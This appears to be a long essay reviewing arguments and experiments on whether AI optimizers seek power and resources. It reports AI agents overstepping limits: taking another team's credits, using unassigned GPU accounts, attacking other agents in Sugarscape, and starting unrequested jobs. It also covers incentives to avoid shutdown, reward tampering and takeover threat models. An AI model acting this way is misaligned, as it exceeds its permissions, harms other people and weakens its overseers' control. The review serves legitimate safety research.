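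One agent can have power in Tarsney's sense without reducing anyone else's. In his example, friends ordering a pizza are all so deferential that each would accept whatever toppings another proposed, so every one of them has absolute power over the order. Power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and will not defer. Tarsney leaves to others the question of when seeking power for oneself means disempowering somebody else. The conflict is easier to see when the power consists of land, because one valley cannot hold both a town and a reservoir.

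### Random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow starts from similar ignorance but reaches a more sceptical conclusion. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are a random assignment of numbers to all the ways the world could be. He then gives her a decision with n options and checks whether any type of option has a better than 1 in n chance of being the rational one. He finds three such biases, towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve her desires, or give her more choices later. He finds no better than even odds that she will act to ensure her survival, improve her own thinking or acquire resources.

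The power system's four orderings out of six are an instance of the third bias, so Gallow agrees with Turner and colleagues on that example. They can differ about survival because they attach desires to different things. In the power system's diagram, everything that might happen after shutdown is one state with one reward. Sia has desires about whole worlds, and a world without her could still turn out in very many ways, some of which she might like a lot.

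Like Thorstad, Gallow objects that something can be valuable to have without being rational to pursue, but his reason is what one would have to give up to get it, rather than moral scruples. He isn't trying to become a billionaire, because he does not value the wealth more than the time it would take.

When a reader raised plans with several steps, Gallow answered that two of the biases he describes then conflict. One favors an early step that gains power, because it opens up more plans and so makes it more likely that one of them is best. The other counts against that step, because those plans leave more to chance. He wrote that he had "no idea which of these biases will win out" in the reader's example. He concludes that the biases give at most weak support to the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome, but his result doesn't prove that random agents leave resources alone.

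Other philosophers doubt even some of the claims Gallow accepts. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals, which would remove the second bias Gallow describes. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (Sharadin) argues that Bostrom's thesis needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, and that the existing accounts do not support the dangerous version.

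Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, replies to Gallow with an argument that doesn't rely on counting goals. If a goal takes time and people can switch the agent off before it finishes, the chance that they will do so lowers the agent's expected success. For example, a power system that has to run for thirty years, with a 1 percent chance of shutdown each year, has a 74 percent chance of reaching the end. This holds for every such goal, as long as the goal doesn't itself depend on the welfare of the people holding the switch and the agent doesn't think they might be correcting a mistake. This is a good answer on survival, where Gallow found no bias. But Clark concedes that the argument shows an incentive to avoid shutdown without predicting that the agent will act on it, because it doesn't establish how large the effect is, and evading the switch may do the agent more harm than good. The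 argument also gives the agent no reason to take a valley, and it concerns an agent that can reason about the people who might override it.

### Dreamland

Thorstad (2026) brings several of these objections together in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He separates what would help an agent from what it is likely to pursue. He also argues that the case for catastrophe needs the much stronger claim that many agents are likely to seek so much power that getting it would permanently disempower humanity.

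Thorstad argues that the theorem of Turner and colleagues supports none of this very directly. It shows that an agent will tend to avoid shutdown, which matters mainly if people would already want to shut the agent down for what it is doing. Power as they define it is just a good position from which to achieve one's goals, and an agent could use that position to save the whales. Turner and colleagues themselves said that the step from keeping options open to seizing resources is a conjecture. Thorstad adds Gallow's point that disempowering people might close off options by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with.

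The gap between pursuing resources and pursuing them to a catastrophic degree is narrower for an indifferent optimizer than for an agent with scruples. The optimizer is limited only by whether it has a use for more resources and by how hard people make them to get. The theorems count orderings, and that count measures neither limit.

In his most inventive objection, Thorstad replaces the diagram's single off state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that each stand for some harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. Once inside, the agent can move from any state to any other but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do outside, so by the theorem most reward functions favour going in. For the power system, a Dreamland of three states is enough. With the dam and the reactor, that makes five end states, and the highest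 reward lies in Dreamland in three fifths of the orderings.

Thorstad thinks this leaves the theorem's defenders with two bad answers. They can accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, but then developers could remove the danger by telling their systems about it. Or they can deny it by arguing that any sophisticated agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same and would value them about equally. But then the number of states on each side doesn't predict what the agent will do, and the original argument about shutdown assumed that it does.

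The second answer is surely the right one. A defender could add that outcomes should count as separate states only if an agent is likely to value them differently. A dam and a reactor would then count separately because they differ in cost, but two flocks of imaginary sheep would not. That would save the small example, but it gives up the theorem's main attraction, which was that it required no knowledge of the agent's goals. Deciding which differences count would require knowing what kinds of goals training produces.

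Thorstad's last objection is that permuted goals are not the agent's goals. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a person who would rob her, but that does not make it likely that he could have become that person. Adding blackmail and murder to the list greatly increases the number of permutations that favour a crime, without making him any more likely to commit one. He thinks the same applies to an AI that would rather shut down than harm people, because if it learned reasonably well from reasonably good data, it did not get those values by luck alone. Krakovna and Kramar's compatible set partly answers this objection by leaving out the goals that training excludes, but they still treat every goal in that set as equally likely.

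As evidence that AI systems can learn such values, Thorstad reports a conversation with the language model GPT-4o. He asked it to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused, and gave the right moral reasons. The model's ability to identify the decent answer is some evidence against the idea that it would follow instructions so literally that the results were disastrous. It is much weaker evidence about how a system would act if it had laboratories to work with and was under time pressure.

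The government in the running example doesn't need to consider permutations, because it wrote the objective itself. It knows that the system minimizes cost and that the valley is 10 million dollars cheaper than the desert. Counting the other objectives it might have written would not help it predict what the system will do with the valley. The theorems are more useful to developers who have trained a system and don't know what goal it has learned, but the theorems don't establish which goals are likely, so those developers have to decide that themselves.

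## What trained systems have done with resources

The theorems leave open which goals training produces and whether agents with those goals take more than they need. Experiments can address both questions. One of the simplest put an agent with no concept of people in a world that contained only trees.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, trained an agent to chop trees on a grid of 10 by 10 squares, which started with ten trees. Each tree it chopped earned one point and disappeared. New trees grew at random, and they grew faster when more trees were standing. With n trees left, the chance of a new one at each step was

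r(n) = 0.3 × log(1 + n) / log(11)

with a minimum of one in a million. When nine trees are standing, a new one appears every three or four steps on average. When only one is left, the wait is about twelve steps, and when none is left it is a million. An agent that wants points in the long run should therefore chop slowly when trees are scarce.

The agent acted and learned in 256 copies of this grid at once, and nobody reset a grid after a disaster. At first it moved at random and rarely chopped anything, so every improvement in its chopping earned more points. It kept improving until it had cut down all the trees in most of the copies, and then it earned almost nothing for a long time. Eventually it learned to leave the last few trees alone, and the copies settled at six to nine trees each. This recovery depended on the one-in-a-million minimum. When Shah and colleagues set it to zero in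 other runs, the forest never grew back.

The growth formula helps explain the collapse. An agent that reduces its forest from nine trees to one still gets new trees at 30 percent of the earlier rate, so it has little warning of what will happen when it cuts the last one. Shah and colleagues call the failure goal misgeneralization, in which a system competently pursues a goal that fitted its training but differs from the one its designers intended. Until trees became scarce, "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible" were both consistent with the agent's experience.

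This is weaker evidence of resource-seeking than it looks. Chopping trees was the agent's final goal, so it wasn't gathering wood as a means to anything else. Cutting them all down also lost it points, and a better optimizer would have spared the forest, but only for the sake of future wood. If the grid had also contained a river that earned no points, the agent would have had no such reason to spare it.

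Another agent in the same work did collect a resource as a means to an end, and kept collecting it after it had stopped being useful. The agent earned points for apples and lost them when monsters caught it. Shields earned no points, but each one could destroy a monster. Shah and colleagues trained the agent in games of 25 steps, in which monsters were nearly always present, and then tested it in games of 200 steps. It kept going after shields once it had destroyed the monsters, and so collected fewer apples. Agents trained in games of 100 steps, which were long enough to include periods without monsters, didn't do this. This hoarding doesn't follow from Bostrom's argument, because an agent that reasoned well about its goal would have stopped collecting shields once they were useless.

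Shah and colleagues deliberately designed many of their examples to produce the failure, so the examples are weak evidence of how often it happens. Krakovna and Kramar's theorem on trained agents doesn't establish the frequency either. Thorstad cites the tree experiment and replies that no known case of misgeneralization comes close to the degree a catastrophe would require, and that many of the cases depend on very simple systems. He is right about the scale, but his point about simplicity applies less well to language models, which are not simple and can act on real computers.

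### Fish, sugar and other people's energy

Language models have also exhausted resources they needed. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), groups of language-model agents shared a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Each run lasted twelve simulated months unless the resource collapsed first. No model kept the resource going in all five runs of all three scenarios, and small models such as Llama-3-8B never got past the first month. The models did best with the fishery, possibly because it involved only fish, while the pasture involved both grass and sheep. As with the trees, this looks more like bad planning than a drive to acquire resources.

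In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put eight language models into a world based on Sugarscape, a simulation in which agents forage on a grid. Moving used 2 units of energy and standing still used 1, while a food source supplied 50. An agent that ran out of energy died. Agents could give energy to others, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. In the basic version, the prompt described these rules but set no goal.

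When food was plentiful, agents running on GPT-4.1-mini mostly stopped moving once they had abundant energy and could no longer reproduce. GPT-4o agents kept exploring. In a harsher test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 percent of trials, and two Gemini models attacked in 50 percent. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave energy away in 83.3 percent of trials.

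Masumori and Ikegami then added a sentence telling the models that they were players in a simulation game, and GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7 percent. They took this as a sign that its earlier attacks came from a genuine survival instinct. But the model could equally be acting out whatever kind of story the prompt suggests. The prompt listed each agent's parent and descendants and asked it to describe its "thoughts and feelings", which sounds like a story about a living creature. The samples also seem to be small, since all the attack rates are multiples of one sixth, as they would be with six trials per condition. If there were six, a gap as large as five attacks versus one would arise by chance about one time in twelve.

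These agents had no task, so the experiment can't show that they took more than a task needed. Masumori and Ikegami trace the behaviour to human writing, which is full of reasoning about survival. That explanation is plausible, and if it is correct, the attacks are poor evidence of how an optimizer that had learned nothing from people would behave.

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave language models bounded goals in a long control task to test whether they would drift into maximizing without limit, like a paperclip maximizer. In a summary of the work, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Gupta reported that such failures clearly do occur, which they found strange. If the same thing happens in realistic jobs, it is a problem for the view that bounded goals keep systems safe, because systems may not stay within the limits in their instructions.

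### Five hundred credits

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) looked more directly for instrumental goals. Its hypothesis was that models trained by reinforcement learning to achieve results would pursue such goals more than models tuned on human feedback. In one case, a model told to make money tried to copy itself. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026), a later test, was designed to resemble ordinary work more closely and to avoid prompts that push a model towards misbehaviour.

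Each of its seven tasks has an official way to finish the job and a shortcut that usually breaks a rule. In one task, a team is about to run out of cloud-computing credits. The agent can scale down the team's services and ask for an extension, or it can take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In another, the agent can meet a deadline by running a job on graphics processors through an account it wasn't assigned.

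Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues ran ten models through eight versions of every task, three times each, for a total of 1,680 runs. The models took shortcuts in 86 runs, or 5.1 percent. Two Gemini models took 57 of the shortcuts, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took none.

Comparing the versions suggests that agents took the shortcut partly because it was useful, as Omohundro and Bostrom would expect. In the basic version, where the official route worked, agents took the forbidden shortcut in 4 of 210 runs. When the software blocked the official route, they took it in 37 of 210. Telling them that success was critical made no difference. In two further versions, the rules permitted the shortcut, and agents used it in about 8 percent of runs when it helped with the task and about half a percent when it didn't.

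The amounts were modest, however. In one run, scaling down had left the team 500 credits short, and the model GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team and wrote that finance would sort it out later. In the same situation, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. GLM-5.1 broke a rule, but it took only what its task needed. An agent maximizing the team's chance of staying in credit might have taken more as a reserve against further shortfalls. Drexler would expect this restraint from a system with a bounded task, although the other team still lost its credits.

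Small changes to the setting also had large effects. In a follow-up on three blocked tasks, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. A reminder to report obstacles instead of breaking the rules reduced this to 4 of 18. Giving the models an accepted way to record that they were stuck had the same effect.

Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (*SysAdmin*, 2026) measured excess more directly. They made seven models administrators of a Linux computer and defined the minimum access and resources each job required. Anything an agent acquired beyond that minimum could count as power-seeking. Of 2,800 tasks, an AI judge flagged 51, or 1.82 percent, and human reviewers agreed with 40 of the flags. The score for acquiring resources, which covers hoarding and unnecessary data collection, averaged 0.87 percent before any human correction.

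More than half of the 40 cases came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which tended to start on later jobs in its queue before anyone had assigned them. Azarm and colleagues attribute some of this to hallucination, since the model made up instructions for jobs it knew only by name, so even these low rates may be too high. They may also be too low, because the judge was told to overlook unneeded use of administrator rights where this is standard practice, and because each task ended after at most 25 turns. The flagged share rose from 1.0 percent in tasks of up to five turns to 8.7 percent in tasks of 16 to 20. Azarm and colleagues suggest that jobs lasting days or weeks might give such behaviour more opportunity to develop.

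Outside such tests, Alibaba's agent ROME diverted computing capacity to uses that were neither requested in its tasks nor needed to complete them, according to its training report, *Let It Flow* (2025).

### Telling a model to ignore side effects

*Beyond the greenwash* (Northen and Wang, 2026) came closer to the subject than the work on credits and computers. It asked language models to make management decisions in which one option did irreversible ecological harm for a quick gain and another was good for everyone concerned. Northen and Wang raised the pressure in steps, which included making a single metric the sole objective, threatening to decommission the model, and telling it to ignore side effects.

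In tests by Northen and Wang, a mid-sized Qwen model chose the harmful option about a quarter of the time, averaged over the levels of pressure, and 64 to 77 percent of the time in what they call tail scenarios. Extra training on texts about mutually beneficial outcomes cut the average to between 0.4 and 8.6 percent, depending on the training method. The average rose to 97 percent when the original model was given a system prompt to talk warmly about sustainability but base its choice on the near-term business figure.

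So an instruction can make a model that knows a lot about living things choose almost as an indifferent optimizer would. The government's order for the cheapest possible power supply is a similar instruction. However, the best of the 21 current models that Northen and Wang tested hardly ever chose the harmful option under the standard pressure. The choices were also hypothetical, and the models had to make them within 16 tokens. A model that picks a bad option from a list might behave better or worse if it had to plan and build the dam itself.

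### Game players and protein predictors

Specialized systems have a much cleaner record. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go from the rules alone and beat the strongest programs of its day. Its AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence. There are no reports of either system trying to acquire computers, money or anything else outside its task. Neither has a model of human society, and both do their work far better than any person could. They are good evidence for Drexler's claim that great ability in a task doesn't make a system seek resources.

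AlphaZero and AlphaFold are poor evidence about what an optimizer indifferent to people would do if it could affect more of the world, since AlphaZero can only make legal moves and AlphaFold can only output a structure. Game-playing systems do acquire resources within their games when these help them win. AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II, mines minerals and builds new bases because it needs minerals to build armies. AlphaGo, which plays Go, often gave up territory late in games it was winning because it was trained to win by any margin. In both cases, the amount the system took depended on what it was trained to achieve.

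The evidence is thinnest for capable optimizers that know nothing about people and can act widely in the world. Language models can act widely, but they learned about people from text. Their restraint with other people's budgets may come from what people have written about property and honesty, and the attacks in Sugarscape may come from what people have written about hunger. Neither behaviour would necessarily carry over to a system that had learned only from terrain and machinery. The systems researchers have tested that knew nothing about people could affect very little of the world. Some produced only moves or structures, and others, including the agents in SafeLife, a game built for studying side effects, did their damage on small grids. A few evolved electronic circuits exploited surroundings that nobody had modelled for them, but they were capable of very little.

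A more informative experiment would train an agent on terrain, weather and machines in a large simulated landscape, with no people in it and no human text. The agent would then get a bounded task, such as supplying a fixed amount of power, and more land and fuel than the task requires. The experimenters could vary whether the surplus improved the agent's score and measure how much the agent took. If it took land that could not improve its score, that would be evidence against the view that bounded optimizers leave resources alone. If it took land only when the land helped, the result would fit the views of both Drexler and Bostrom, who disagree mainly about how often real tasks reward taking more.

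## Whether the incentive reaches beyond the world the agent models

An agent in such an experiment could plan to take land because its model would contain land. Many narrow optimizers have models that contain no land, money or computers. According to the containment argument, such systems will not seek these things however capable they become, because a planner compares the futures its model can describe and picks the action that leads to the best one. If nothing in the model represents a data centre, none of those futures includes capturing one, so the planner has no reason to do it.

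Chess is the clearest case. A chess program's model contains the positions of the pieces, whose turn it is, and what each legal move does. The program tries each move in the model, then each reply, and so on to a certain depth, and scores the positions it reaches. If every position allows 30 moves, looking three moves ahead means scoring 27,000 positions, and looking four ahead means scoring 810,000. A computer 30 times as fast could look one move further in the same time. Real programs skip most of these positions, but they also play better with more computing time.

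A faster computer would help the program win, as Omohundro's argument requires, but the program can't plan to get one because its plans contain only legal moves. Computing speed also doesn't affect the quantity the program estimates. If White can force a win from some position, that is true whether a phone or a supercomputer examines it. A faster machine makes the estimate more accurate, but the program's model doesn't include the machine.

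Chess programs are contained by what they model, not by the game itself. Tournament programs also have a routine that divides their clock time among their moves. Because this routine represents time, a program can move quickly now to save minutes for a difficult endgame. The routine cannot represent the organizers, who could give the program more time. For Omohundro's chess robot to have a reason to break into other computers, its model would have to include the world outside the game. The agent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorems has such a model, which represents every region of its universe from the start, even those the agent cannot affect until it acquires the means to travel there. Their theorems, like the later ones that count states, therefore cannot show what happens to a region that the model leaves out.

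Michael Cohen, a computer scientist who thinks advanced agents could well kill everyone, accepts this reasoning. In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, he wrote that an agent that doesn't understand how its actions could change its reward function "will not try to make this happen". He also considered whether developers could use this idea deliberately, by making an agent assume in all its predictions that nobody will press its off switch. The agent would then not try to guard the switch. But its model would still include power cables and bombs, and before anyone pressed the switch, it might start another program that could finish its plan. A chess program's model leaves out nearly everything, whereas leaving one item out of a rich model blocks only the plans that involve that item.

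The containment argument assumes that a system's behaviour comes from planning with a fixed model. Some systems don't plan, some training processes respond to things the system cannot represent, and some models expand to cover more of the world.

### An oscillator that became a radio

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes how Paul Layzell used an evolutionary search to design a circuit that would oscillate 25,000 times a second, with ten transistors and none of the capacitors that normally set the timing. A computer generated wiring plans, and a board of programmable switches turned each plan into a real circuit in less than a thousandth of a second. The computer scored each circuit's output and bred new plans from the better ones. Neither the circuits nor the search had any model of electronics.

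Random wiring hardly ever oscillates, so Layzell also gave points for strong output, even if it was only noise. Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1 percent of the target frequency. But some circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They had apparently amplified radio signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory, which were steady enough to pass as oscillation during the two milliseconds of sampling. The copper tracks on the board served as an aerial. Many of the circuits that didn't oscillate also put out a higher voltage when somebody brought a hand near.

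Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not have produced the radio, because its programmers would have had to decide beforehand which parts of the surroundings could affect a circuit. By the same reasoning, a program that learns chess on simulated boards is safer than one that competes for real hardware. Suppose two chess programs share a computer during training, and a random change makes one of them reserve more memory than it needs. With less memory left, its opponent searches less deeply and loses more often, so selection keeps the change. The winner has acquired a resource that its model doesn't contain. This couldn't happen if training changed only the numbers inside a network of fixed size, since every version would use the same amount of memory.

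An older device came closer to acquiring a resource. In 1958 the cyberneticist Gordon Pask put electrodes into a dish of iron salts. Current made metal threads grow, and unused threads dissolved. He increased the current whenever the threads behaved as he wanted. Within about half a day, a dish had grown a structure that could distinguish a tone of 50 cycles a second from one of 100, although nobody had given it a sensor for sound. The structure got more current by responding to a part of its surroundings that no designer had connected to it.

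However, this sort of selection is poorly suited to taking over a power grid or a data centre, because it keeps a change only if the change brings some benefit when it appears. The radio signals were already in the room, and a circuit that picked them up even faintly could score a little better. Capturing a data centre takes many steps that bring no benefit until the last one. The results of selection can also be fragile. Some of Layzell's oscillators stopped working when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

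### Saving water for next month

Most AI training adjusts a system's internal numbers to reduce its error on each example. It usually gives the system no credit for the effect of its outputs on later examples. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, showed that a second layer of training can supply that credit. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's data caused by its own outputs. They call an incentive for a behaviour present if the behaviour would improve performance. The incentive is revealed if a learner with enough capacity and experience would pick up the behaviour more often than by chance, and hidden otherwise.

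In one test, a learner forecasts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best forecasts are 0 and 0. But whenever its forecast for the second number is above 0.5, the first number will be exactly 0 at the next step. A forecast just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the present squared error and removes the first number's variance, σ², from the next step's error. This reduces the total error if σ² is above 0.25, but only a learner that gets credit for the next step benefits from it.

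Ordinary training almost never led to such forecasts. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. They kept the measure of error the same. With large populations, the learners often came to make the sacrifice.

The same process could lead a system to hoard. Suppose engineers run 20 copies of a program, each operating a dam in a different valley, and train every copy to minimize the current day's cost. Each month they delete the four copies with the highest total costs and duplicate the four with the lowest. A copy that happens to hold back water early in the month has to buy some power elsewhere for a few days, but its fuller reservoir then drives the turbines harder, and its total cost for the month is lower. Storing water therefore becomes more common among the copies,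 although no copy's objective extends beyond the day.

A second test weakens the case for short horizons as a safeguard. The agent could invest by giving up half a point now to gain a full point at the next step, and the researchers set its discount factor to zero so that it would count only the present reward. Under population-based training, it often invested anyway. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the reward for each action, sometimes did so even without population-based training. In three of five runs, it invested 80 to 90 percent of the time. An agent that mostly repeats its last action usually invests right after investing, so it credits the current investment with the reward that the previous one earned.

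Krueger and colleagues also built a simulated news service. Population-based training made its recommendations accurate sooner but also changed readers' interests more. They designed the simulation so that seeing an article always increased interest in its topic, which made some change certain. The extra change appeared only among learners that were more than 60 percent accurate, so weak systems may give no warning of it.

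Their remedy is to move learners between copies of the environment, so that one learner's investment benefits the next to arrive. In the dam example, each program would move to a new valley every morning and leave its stored water behind. The remedy worked well in the two small tests, although some small populations still invested up to 20 percent of the time. It did not work well in the news service.

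### The number on the box

Programmers can give a chess program a complete model of chess, but nobody can write out a complete model of the real world. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen pointed out that an agent acting in the real world therefore has to learn its model. That model may come to include the equipment that delivers the agent's reward.

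Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an agent that learns its goal from observations can never be sure whether the goal is the message it receives or what that message describes. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* explains this with a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number from 0 to 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent's experience fits two hypotheses: the reward equals the number on the box, or it equals the number the camera reads. The agent can test these by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the number on the paper, so the agent has reason to control what the camera reads.

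It would also have a use for unlimited energy, since more energy could always make the camera a little safer from asteroids, cosmic rays and people. The conclusion that this leaves no energy for us rests on six assumptions:

- The agent forms hypotheses about its surroundings at least as well as a person does.
- It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and probably acts rationally on them.
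- It has no strong initial bias against the idea that its reward comes from the physical equipment.
- It can test that idea, and the test would cost it little.
- If nobody can find a theoretical reason why something is impossible, an agent with a wide enough choice of actions can probably do it.
- A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a weaker one at any game it is possible to win.

The third assumption is the one that matters for containment, and Cohen concedes in the essay that it would probably fail for an agent that has only ever seen chessboards. "The world is a chessboard" is a much shorter description than one that includes the Earth, a computer simulating chess and a memory cell that records wins. Suppose an agent halves a hypothesis's starting probability for every extra bit its description needs. If the longer description needs 1,000 more bits, the agent will in effect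 never consider it, because every game of chess fits both descriptions. An agent that already models the Earth for its work might need only ten more bits to pick out the memory cell. That hypothesis would start about a thousand times less likely than its rival, but this could still be likely enough to justify an experiment that takes few resources.

Cohen also places AlphaFold in a small world of this kind, but he doubts that many advanced agents will stay in one, because developers will be able to build them on ready-made world models and a very advanced agent could choose useful small problems for itself. Deliberately leaning towards optimism, he gave a 3 percent chance that the third assumption would fail for at least 90 percent of the very advanced agents whose operators take no steps to avoid his six conditions. This is a forecast about what people will build, and Drexler would make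 a different one because he expects bounded services to perform most tasks.

A commenter on the essay raised a different objection, that an agent might understand where its reward comes from without pursuing it. Similarly, a monk may understand that narcotics would feel better than any meditation and still refuse them, because he doesn't want to become someone who pursues them. Cohen replied that an agent placed in an unfamiliar video game can succeed only by finding out what produces reward and then doing it, whatever its deeper motive. His reply is convincing for agents that have to keep learning from reward while they work, but less so for an agent whose training is over, since it may be following goals it already has.

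There is now some evidence that training can move language models in the direction Cohen describes. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained copies of OpenAI's o3 on invented documents about what earns reward from its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. They used versions from a training run without safety training. A late version broke a promise in order to finish a task 87 percent of the time if the documents said that the grader rewards finishing, and 9 percent of the time if they said that it rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent, so the model's beliefs about the grader affected its behavior much more later in training. But a language model can read about graders, so this one did not have to discover something outside its model of the world, and trying to please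 a grader is very different from seizing it.

Much narrower systems also learn about things outside their task. Højmark and colleagues mention a pneumonia classifier from 2018 that learned, from images alone, to recognize which hospital had taken an X-ray. The hospital is a useful clue if one has many more pneumonia patients than another. To plan, though, the classifier would also have to represent how its answers could change those hospitals. Training on a fixed set of labelled images doesn't reward learning this, because the classifier's answers don't affect which image comes next.

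The reader who gave the monk example could follow Cohen's argument as far as tampering with reward but not as far as catastrophe. The step to catastrophe depends on the agent always having a use for more energy, and a short-sighted agent may not. Cohen agrees that a short horizon casts serious doubt on his fourth assumption, because an experiment would then take up more of the time the agent cares about. The Q-learning result is a reason to test whether a supposedly short-sighted agent really is short-sighted. Cohen's argument also doesn't cover systems that only imitate people. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) rejects several arguments that those systems would cause extinction.

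### A river that isn't in the model

Even perfect containment limits only what a system seeks. It does not limit what the system destroys. Suppose a river carries 100 cubic metres of water a second past a town, and the power system can divert w of them into a canal that feeds its turbines. The flow left for the town is r = 100 − w. The model contains the canal and the turbines but neither r nor the town. Over thirty years, the diverted water saves

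S(w) = 20√w

million dollars. Each extra cubic metre saves less than the one before, but S(w) never stops rising, so the system diverts everything and r falls to zero. Leaving the town 5 cubic metres a second would have reduced the savings from 200 million dollars to about 195 million.

The system would do the same if its model included r but its objective gave r no weight. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in *Law Informs Code* (2022), described how, in general, an optimizer whose objective depends on only some of the variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values".

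Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). In their model, people care about several attributes of the world, but the objective includes only some of them. Increasing any included attribute always raises the score, and all the attributes draw on shared resources. If the optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the system could lower one further and use the freed resources to raise an included attribute.

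The condition about shared resources is important. If each cubic metre of canal capacity cost 1.25 million dollars to dig, the net saving would be

S(w) = 20√w − 1.25w

which is highest at w = 64. The town would keep 36 cubic metres a second because digging is expensive, and it would lose them if digging became cheap. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that people can do better by revising the objective as the results come in. Here, that would require somebody to notice the falling river while there was still time to add it.

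The system has no incentive to dry out the riverbed. If the town piped in water from a lake that the system doesn't use, the system would leave the pipe alone, whereas a system with the goal of keeping the town dry would cut it. But the system does have an incentive to keep its canal full. If the residents opened a gate to let water past, the system would detect the drop in the canal and try to restore the flow, perhaps by closing the gate, even if its model didn't include the people who opened it.

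Something similar can happen with a model that takes no actions of its own. Krueger and colleagues cite a case in which asthma patients had a lower predicted risk from pneumonia because doctors had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that gave them less care because of the prediction would have removed the treatment that lowered their risk.

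## Whether a system that only produces outputs can acquire resources

The pneumonia model only gave each patient a risk score, and the hospital decided how to act on it. Many proposals for safe AI rely on the same arrangement, in which a system only produces an output, such as a design, a proof or an answer, and people decide what to do with it. Such a system can't buy land or dig a mine, so it could acquire resources only through whoever acts on its output. Whether it has any reason to do so depends on what it is scored on.

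Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, devised a test for such reasons. They draw the situation as a diagram in which each arrow runs from a cause to its effect. One node is the system's decision D, another is its utility U, and the others are variables such as the price of fuel or the level of a river. The system has an instrumental control incentive over a variable X if influencing X is a means to higher utility. To check this, they keep the decision as it is but give X the value it would have had under some other decision d. The incentive exists if this changes the expected utility under every optimal policy:

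E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U]

Everitt and colleagues prove that this is possible only if a chain of arrows runs from the decision, through X, to the utility.

### Two design engines

Imagine two engines that print designs for the government's one-gigawatt power plant. They search in the same way and differ only in how they get their scores. For the "desk engine", a simulator reads the drawings and adds up a cost:

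design → simulated plant → simulated cost → score

People may then build the plant, which adds a separate branch:

design → built plant → land, rivers and people

Nothing on that branch leads back to the score. For the "field engine", people build the plant, run it and record what it costs:

design → built plant → measured cost → score

Suppose each engine prints design P, but the builders build design Q by mistake. The desk engine's score stays the same, because the simulator has already costed P. The field engine's score becomes the cost of Q. So only the field engine has an instrumental control incentive over the built plant, and over any land, water or fuel that affects the plant's costs.

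The field engine can act on this incentive by printing. It could specify twice the land the plant needs, so that nobody can build upstream, or include control software that bids for the neighbours' water whenever this lowers the measured cost. The builders would then acquire the land and install the software. Since both engines have the same action space, limiting a system to printing doesn't remove its incentive to affect the world unless its score also stops depending on the world.

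Everitt and colleagues propose a similar change for a system that recommends posts. If the system is scored on real clicks, it has an incentive to change its users' opinions so that they click more. Scoring it instead on the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the users removes this incentive. Everitt and colleagues add that the model must predict what the original users would click, not what users would click after earlier posts had changed their opinions.

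A simulator needs the same precaution. If engineers refit it every year to data from finished plants, this year's design affects next year's scores through the plant built from it. If training rewards the desk engine for those later scores, the engine has an incentive to affect the world. Training can do this by accident, as it did with the copied programs that stored water.

The criterion shows where an incentive is possible, but not how strong it is. Applying it also requires knowing which variables affect which. An engineer drawing the causal diagram for Layzell's oscillator would probably have left out the radio signals from nearby computers.

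### A plant with free water

Everitt and colleagues do not count side effects as incentives. A system whose score doesn't depend on a river's water level has no incentive to control the river, even if every optimal design would drain it. The desk engine can therefore cause a water shortage without seeking water.

Suppose the simulator prices steel, fuel and labour, but its programmers set the price of water to zero because local law lets landowners pump it for free. The engine compares three cooling systems, with invented figures:

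| Cooling | Cost over thirty years | Water used per day |
|---|---|---|
| Evaporative | 2.00 billion dollars | 48,000 cubic metres |
| Hybrid | 2.05 billion dollars | 12,000 cubic metres |
| Dry | 2.15 billion dollars | None |

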